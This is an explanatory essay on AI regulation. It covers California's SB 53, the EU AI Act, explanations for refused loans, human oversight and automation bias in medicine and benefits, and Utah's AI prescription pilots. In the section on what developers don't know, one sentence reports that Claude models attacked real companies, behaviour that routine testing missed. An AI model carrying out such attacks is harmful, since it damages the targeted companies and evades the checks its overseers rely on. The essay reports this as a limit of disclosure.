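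The California law focuses narrowly on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. A hospital choosing a chatbot can learn from these documents how the developer tested for catastrophic risk, but it may find nothing about whether the chatbot notices dangerous drug interactions. Neither law requires makers of sepsis alerts or credit scores to publish anything.

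These documents also don't help a user decide whether to believe a particular answer. The survey for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks people to imagine they are policymakers who have asked a chatbot about AI rules. The answer can come with a label saying that AI wrote it, a list of sources, or an explanation in which the chatbot says it reviewed policy documents. The sources seem the most valuable because the user can open them, while a chatbot can write that it reviewed documents whether or not it did.

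### The hospital or bank that buys the system

A hospital buying a sepsis alert needs to know how the developer defined sepsis, which inputs the model uses, which hospitals supplied the records, and how many alerts were correct at the developer's recommended threshold. The hospital also needs to be told about every later change so it can repeat its own tests.

American regulators have tried to make suppliers provide such information. A 2024 rule from the US health department required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 items about each predictive tool they supply, including its inputs, its purpose, uses to avoid and any outside validation. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider deregulation. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks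 and how to interpret the output.

A bank has a legal duty to explain a refusal, but it may be unable to do so even with all the right documents, because much of the evidence is held elsewhere or no longer exists. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes a typical decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human steps that several companies control. The deployer often records what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but it may not record the model version, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, or the processing that turned the model's output into a decision. If the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to tell which version rejected an applicant.

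The AI Act only partly solves this. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. A bank should therefore settle its access to records in the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. It can ask for a dated record of every version and a copy of the settings behind each decision. Before signing, it should pick an old test case and ask the supplier to reconstruct the result. The bank also has to store the original answers, because a language model may answer differently each time even if nothing has changed.

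### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't simply write that her score was too low.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, applied lenders' duty to explain adverse credit decisions to black-box models. Its Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, which in effect limits the models they can use. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The circular also warned that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

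The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The circular had only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require banks to give rejected applicants specific reasons. But the Bureau no longer has a published position that a bank breaks the law by using a model too complex to explain, so a rejected applicant might have to persuade a court that it does.

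A lender's notice of refusal can be lawful and still give the applicant very little information. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short. Lenders can also identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant with either the average of those who just qualified or the average of all applicants, and this choice can change the reasons given for the same refusal.

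### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

Counterfactual explanations can be more precise. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without opening the black box. Suppose a bank approves loans at 60 points, and its model works like this, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 20 × missed payments − 15 (if the applicant's postcode is on a list)

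An applicant earns $54,000, owes $9,000, has one missed payment on record and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 108 − 27 − 20 − 15 = 46, and the bank refuses the loan. Any one of four changes would have reversed the decision:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income higher by $7,000 | 60 |
| Debt lower by $4,700 | 60.1 |
| No missed payment | 66 |
| A postcode not on the list | 61 |

The formula is simple so that a reader can check the sums. A bank that uses a neural network could produce the same kind of table by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model.

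The bank then has to choose which change to tell her about. It might leave out the missed payment and the postcode because she can't easily change either. For the rest, the usual method picks the smallest change, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies between applicants:

distance = change ÷ typical variation

If income typically varies by $14,000 and debt by $7,000, the higher income has a distance of 0.5 and the lower debt a distance of 0.67, so the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $61,000. If debt had also varied by $14,000, its distance would have been 0.34, and the bank would have told her about her debt instead.

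The bank's counterfactual is true, but it can still hide the applicant's two best grounds for complaint. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The letter gives her no reason to look for that mistake, and correcting it would have got her the loan. The letter also doesn't tell her that her postcode lowered her score by 15 points, which could be evidence of discrimination if the listed postcodes are mostly black neighbourhoods.

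The letter also doesn't guarantee approval in the future. By the time she finds a job that pays $7,000 more, the bank may have retrained the model, or her short time in the new job may count against her. A better letter would list every input with its recorded value and show all four changes. She would then know what to dispute, though the letter still wouldn't justify the 20 points for a missed payment.

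### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about how much explanation that required.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain to a woman the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Court held that a complex formula isn't enough, because she could not understand it. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

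Dun & Bradstreet also couldn't refuse disclosure just by claiming a trade secret. A company that claims one has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR right mostly covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court ruled that a company producing a credit score can itself be making such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. This usefully puts the duty on the company that has the evidence. But a bank can argue that the right doesn't cover its decisions because an employee properly reviews them.

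Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses and is meant for cases where a person makes the final decision with help from AI. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Because of the Digital Omnibus, people probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a bank that rents its model will owe explanations that only its supplier may be able to produce.

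### What developers don't know, and what nobody checks

Disclosure for general-purpose models is seriously limited because developers can't disclose what they don't know. Anthropic could not have used a system card to warn of the Claude models' attacks on real companies, because its routine tests had missed that behaviour.

Opacity only partly excuses a company from disclosing information about its algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies can disclose a great deal about an algorithm nobody understands, because people chose its objective, training data and design. Developers can also disclose what they don't know. If a chatbot's model card had to state that nobody had tested the chatbot on messages from patients, a hospital would know to run that test itself.

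SB 53 partly rests on the idea that disclosure now can help legislators write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies choose their own precautions, makes them publish the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it.

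Disclosure is useful only if someone checks it. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the penalty matters only if the state discovers the falsehood. Few people will read a 200-page system card. The public can still benefit if journalists, researchers and rival companies read it, but most of them can't rerun the tests it reports.

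An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and some critics think it is too light. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI, though the principles come from a framework that legislators never adopted. The state government now wants to go further than SB 53, which has been in effect for less than a year. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a report by state advisers, who don't think disclosure is enough for the most powerful models and recommend that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing.

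### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often argue that people will game a system if they are told how it works. New York City school officials gave this reason, along with trade secrecy, for not telling parents how the admissions lottery worked, although the lottery depends partly on random numbers that no parent can change.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must rely on a feature that is an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation cares about. People must be able to change that feature, and the change must be worthwhile for them. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

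Suppose a credit score penalises people who use more than half of their credit-card limit. An applicant who knows this can ask for a higher limit, which improves her score without reducing her debt. That meets all four conditions. If she instead pays off $4,700 because the bank told her it would help, she becomes a safer borrower, and the bank has no reason to object. Applicants also can't game fixed attributes such as age. Complex models are often harder to game because an outsider can't tell which combination of changes would help, so the gaming argument against disclosure is often weakest for the most opaque systems.

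Trade secrecy can encourage companies to innovate by stopping rivals from copying work they didn't pay for. But if a city commissions a system, the price already covers development, so the developer doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a company selling the same product to many customers has a better case for secrecy. Even then, trade-secret law normally limits how long the secret lasts by letting rivals buy the product and take it apart, which they can't do with a scoring model that never leaves the vendor's computers.

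Cofone and Strandburg also point out that the organisation asking for secrecy has interests of its own. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, can profit from serving them badly. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make decisions about people as agents of the public. This description fits a benefits agency well but a private bank less so, since a bank works for its shareholders. Even so, a bank can use secrecy to hide a careless model just as easily.

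### Giving each audience what it needs

The two authors' answer is graded disclosure, in which different audiences get different information and evidence of a problem triggers more. A version for the bank's loan model might look like this:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The model's purpose, the source of its training data, and its error rates for each group |
| The applicant | Her recorded data, the main reasons, and the changes that would have reversed the decision |
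| The regulator | The model, its thresholds and the full test records, in confidence |

Rival banks would see only the public material. Developers would find it hard to object that a regulator might game the system or exploit its secrets, since regulators don't apply for loans or sell software. SB 53 already has some of these features. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

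Cofone and Strandburg would use error rates to decide when an organisation has to disclose more, because publishing them does not reveal how to game or copy a system. If errors fall mostly on one group or in one direction, the law would presume a problem, and the organisation would have to explain the pattern or disclose more.

Legislators would need to define "mostly" carefully. Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its system flags 500 claims, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. The system looks far too ready to accuse if we count its errors, because it wrongly flagged 420 honest claims and missed only 20 fraudulent ones. But it looks too lenient if we compare error rates, because it flagged about 4% of the honest claims and missed 20% of the fraudulent ones. The law should require the agency to publish the raw counts, since the agency will quote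 the rates and the claimants' lawyers will quote the totals.

A bank's published error rates would cover only the applicants it accepted. It could learn about some of the others by approving a small random sample of those who scored just below the threshold and recording how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, so a regulator might reasonably start with the largest lenders.

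## Assigning people to oversee the system

An AI system will still make mistakes after its developer has tested it and an auditor has approved it, so many laws require a person to oversee it. Legislators find this reassuring because a doctor or judge can notice an odd result without understanding the model that produced it. Stanovsky and colleagues, who don't think tests can guarantee safety, would have a person approve every high-risk output. But in experiments, people often follow a system's wrong advice and overrule its correct advice. Whether oversight helps depends heavily on how an organisation arranges it.

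### Forms of oversight

Some organisations make a person approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer reviews the model's recommendation to refuse a loan and confirms or changes it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that neither arrangement guarantees control. The overseer may not understand the system well enough to see that it is failing, or may be too slow to intervene, as when software trades shares in fractions of a second.

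A hospital can also have someone review a sample of decisions afterwards. If a reviewer rechecks 500 of 10,000 discharge letters and finds errors in 20, the error rate is about 4%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The hospital learns that it has a problem, but most of the patients with faulty letters get no help because nobody rechecked their letters. Or the hospital can hear appeals, which direct the reviewer to decisions that someone has reason to dispute, but they help only the people who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it.

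Having a person approve each output also doesn't help when the system misses a case. A nurse can dismiss a false sepsis alert, but she has nothing to review if no alert fires. Epic's first model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A nurse may even watch a patient less closely because the system hasn't issued an alert.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, which, like the other high-risk duties, doesn't apply yet. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build the means of oversight into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

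- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

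Article 14 sets no standard for how well the overseers must perform. A developer has to help them "remain aware" of automation bias, but nobody has to measure how many of the system's errors they catch.

### What human-factors specialists recommend

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an association of more than 3,000 psychologists, engineers and other specialists, has spent decades studying how people work with automation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* makes 11 recommendations, four of which apply to all AI. Under those four, developers should label AI output and identify its sources, label fabricated content as fake, expose and remove biases, and accept liability for how their systems perform.

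The other seven are for uses that affect people's safety, such as healthcare and driving. The system should explain each output and show how confident it is and how reliable its data are. It should warn the operator when she needs to take over, and revert to a safe state if it fails. Developers should retrain users after every update. Before a system can work without an operator, it should have to pass certification showing that it is at least as safe as an experienced, unimpaired person.

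The last and most demanding recommendation is that developers of safety-critical systems test them with representative users in realistic conditions, and show that operators can notice a failure and take control in time, even when bored or distracted. If a car gives four seconds' warning and a daydreaming driver needs seven to take control, her presence doesn't make the car safe.

According to HFES, even well-intentioned people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for evidence about it, so the machine's bias can reinforce their own. They also rarely know which situations the system handles badly.

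### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), an influential critic of the legal mandates, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

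An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Giving officials discretion goes further than requiring a signature, but they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London who checked face-recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and Green found little evidence that its usual components, such as explanations of the output, help people catch errors.

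He mainly argues that the task is close to impossible. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is convincing when the reviewer has the same data as the model, but weaker when she has information that the model lacks, such as that a defendant has just found a stable home.

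Green also argues that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because they kept their discretion, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it changes none.

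When something goes wrong, the overseer gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a black man because of a face-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the machine takes the blame, and may also face legal consequences, which protects the organisation that chose the machine.

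Green would keep human oversight but first make an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and that decisions improve. Researchers would test volunteers first, then the officials who will use the tool. The agency would publish its case and wait for approval, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After approval, it would keep tracking how staff use the tool.

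This assigns the burden of proof correctly. But a small town can't run its own experiments, so it would have to rely on a trial conducted elsewhere with similar staff and a similar caseload.

### How wrong advice affects experts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he was surprised to see such experienced radiologists affected.

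A hospital would not buy a system that was wrong on a quarter of mammograms, so the experiment can't show how many errors radiologists would miss in practice. Rarer errors could do less harm in total, but each one might be harder to catch because radiologists would have learned to trust the system.

Experience seems to protect people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the experts' apparent resistance to the false alarms could be partly luck.

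Training overseers helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A hospital that offers only an online course in response to Article 14's concern about automation bias has probably done little to reduce that bias.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

An overseer also has to stay good at the task. In a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Many hospitals now use AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the tool arrived, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network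 reports.

The researchers suggest that doctors had come to depend on the tool, but other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The centres were also performing many more colonoscopies by then, and fatigue can make doctors miss things. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was steeper in centres that had started with higher rates. Skilled doctors may lose the most, or the unusually high rates may simply have fallen back towards the average.

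A Norwegian trial designed to look for this effect didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
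|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first period and the last in either group. Their margin of error is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have dropped to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one. Most of the doctors also used the AI for only about a hundred colonoscopies each, and habits may take longer to change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of a benefit in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a comparison of six doctors in which those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies.

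The question is open, but a hospital that expects staff to take over when the AI fails can protect itself with little effort by having them do some cases without the AI and recording how they perform.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In the largest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

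| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

AI advice usually improved people's decisions. But where the AI was already better than the people, involving them gave worse results than letting the AI decide alone. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69% accurate. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate and people alone were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to trust it.

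*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier face-matching experiments, none of which found that people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI alone. A border force that wants an officer to check every match should therefore have evidence that its own officers improve accuracy, or a reason other than accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between set options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain that could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, although HFES recommends both.

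A reanalysis of the 74 papers behind those experiments may explain this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the papers. The typical participant did 30 trials in a single session without any practice. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the estimate is imprecise. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so it may not have caused the difference.

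The idea is plausible, but it would help radiologists, who get biopsy results, much more than judges, who can't find out whether detaining someone was necessary.

Oversight can also work well when the AI directs people's attention to the cases most likely to need it. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, AI rated each mammogram's risk. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but most of the lower-risk ones got only one reader. Sánchez reports that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common.

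### When the AI is the better diagnostician

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system, which simulates a panel of doctors that proposes diagnoses, orders tests and debates the results. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could use textbooks and the internet got 36% right, and Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports 22% for doctors without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

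Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 doctors in an earlier version of the study couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues. The new study answers that criticism, but its doctors were still generalists, and a hospital would send many of these cases to a specialist or a team. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study that could answer that question.

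Even so, a lead this large makes it hard to explain what a doctor's approval would add. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar ask why, law and ethics aside, a person should be involved at all when always following the AI would be more accurate. Some systems already work without a specialist checking each case. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, also in Sánchez's review, an AI that screens for eye disease worked by itself and caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of patients without the disease.

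A less accurate reviewer can still be valuable if she makes different mistakes. Suppose the errors in Microsoft's emergency cases were independent. The doctor would then be right and the AI wrong in

0.47 × 0.20 ≈ 9% of cases

and the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in

0.80 × 0.53 ≈ 42% of cases

If the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from the AI's 80% to 89%. A doctor who kept her own answer whenever they disagreed would lower it to her own 47%. Doctors and AI probably struggle with many of the same cases, so the possible gain is smaller.

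The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different errors. Combining independent judgements in this way differs from giving one doctor a veto. To get the benefit, a hospital would have the doctor record her diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then treat a disagreement as a reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

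### When review is worth the effort

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They fix half of the 400 errors but also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions. That adds 192 errors, so the total falls only from 400 to 392. At five minutes per decision, the reviews take about 833 hours, or more than 100 hours for each net error removed.

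More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > r × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and r is the share of correct decisions she reverses. With a 4% error rate, c has to be more than 24 times r. Here is what happens if one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Errors removed | Errors added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
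| None | 200 | 192 | 8 |
| The reviewer catches 80% of errors | 320 | 192 | 128 |
| She reverses only 0.5% of correct decisions | 200 | 48 | 152 |
| The system is wrong 10% of the time | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| The system is wrong 1% of the time | 50 | 198 | −148 |
| She sees only the 1,000 least certain cases, which include 240 errors | 120 | 15 | 105 |
| She hears only 200 appeals, half of them justified | 50 | 2 | 48 |

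If the vendor improves the system until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer does more harm than good. An agency should therefore reconsider its review process after a major update, even if the update is an improvement.

Sending the reviewer the cases the system is least certain about removes far more errors per hour than having her check everything. This works only if the system tends to be less certain when it is wrong, and she still won't see its confident mistakes. Reviewing appeals is also efficient, but in this example 300 of the 400 wrong decisions never reach her that way.

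The table counts all errors equally, which few agencies should do. Wrongly stopping a disabled person's benefits is much worse than slightly overpaying someone. The agency could let the reviewer overturn the system's refusals but not its approvals. She would then correct wrongful refusals without adding new ones, though the agency would overpay some people.

An agency can measure c and r before it relies on a reviewer. It can give her past cases with known answers, about 100 with wrong outputs mixed among 1,000 with correct ones, and count how many of each she reverses. This would measure a catch rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points and a reversal rate of 2% to within about one. She should work at her normal pace, because a reviewer given twice the usual time will look better than she is. The agency can then repeat the test after trying changes, such as having her decide before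 she sees the output, which Green considers promising.

### Dignity, appeals and responsibility

Defenders of oversight reply that preventing errors is only part of its purpose. Teodorescu and colleagues note that oversight can also promote human dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a person is involved. They concede that it doesn't solve every problem. Increased trust is a weak argument by itself, because if the person contributes nothing, the public is trusting the system for a bad reason.

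Wood and Rebera make a stronger case, arguing that only people can bear moral responsibility and that people can respond to circumstances no rule covers. A military system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to shoot. Its error rate won't reflect this, because the identification was correct. Similarly, a benefits system may be right that a claimant missed a deadline, but an official who hears that she was in hospital can excuse the delay.

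To do that, the official needs time, the authority to change the result and a chance to hear from the claimant. Someone who approves 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each and never speaks to anyone affected. She can't offer claimants much dignity, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for errors she had no real chance to find. A proper appeal does more for the claimant, though an official can hear far fewer appeals than she could approve decisions.

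Green's critique and this defence are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. An agency can guarantee a hearing with someone who has the power to overturn the decision, without claiming that this person makes a faulty algorithm safe. It can hold the reviewer responsible for how she conducts the hearing, and the executive who bought the system responsible for its error rate and how much time the reviewer gets.

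## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Human review is most useful when a system makes many mistakes, and nobody knows in advance how many a new system will make. An organisation can therefore introduce the system in stages. It decides beforehand what would make it withdraw the system, starts with a narrow use and checks everything, then relaxes the checks if the results are good. A mistake in the first month then affects, say, a hundred people instead of a hundred thousand. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and many hospitals have no reliable way to do that.

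### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system chooses a treatment. State rules normally reserve that decision for licensed clinicians, but Utah can relax such rules for one company for a limited time, in this case 12 months. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) specifies that the exemption is not an endorsement.

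The permitted use is narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments that patients put on their skin. It must stop or call in a person if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

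| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. This differs from the table, which matches the state's own description.

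To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI must also never have missed a mandatory stop. If a patient is seriously harmed, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can end the pilot at any time.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device, which could require review by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot of AI prescription refills, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

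### What a clean record would show

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. After 500 patients with no such event, the limit is about 0.6%. If the app went on to treat 20,000 people, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 120 serious events.

Even those limits are generous to the AI. Two physicians have approved every prescription in the first stage, so a clean record is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. If those 100 patients count towards the 500, the AI will have prescribed by itself for only 400, and the limit for them is 0.75%. Four weeks is also a short time for topical acne treatments, which often take two or three months to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether the patients' skin improved. A clean record would reveal little about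 slower problems, such as a patient becoming pregnant while still using a cream that doctors advise against in pregnancy.

With a sample of 100, the 95% agreement rule is imprecise. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and an AI with a true rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of falling short.

Suppose that in the last stage the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only two are wrong, the chance drops to 19%. Sampling can detect that the system has become much worse, but it will miss most individual errors.

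Acne is still a sensible place to start because most mistakes with acne treatments are minor and reversible, and patients can message a physician at any time. The same number of patients would be far too small for a drug that can cause cardiac arrest.

### What Utah learned from prescription refills

In Utah's earlier pilot with a company called Doctronic, the agreement rate depended on how reviewers counted agreement. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended during the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

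Under a 95% rule, the same results would fail by one count and pass by the other. Nolla's pilot also needs a precise definition of agreement, because two physicians review every case. If each physician independently disagreed with 5% of the AI's choices, both would agree with the AI about 90% of the time, and at least one would agree 99.75% of the time. To limit automation bias, physicians should also write down their own choice before they see the AI's.

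Utah has told its medical board that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

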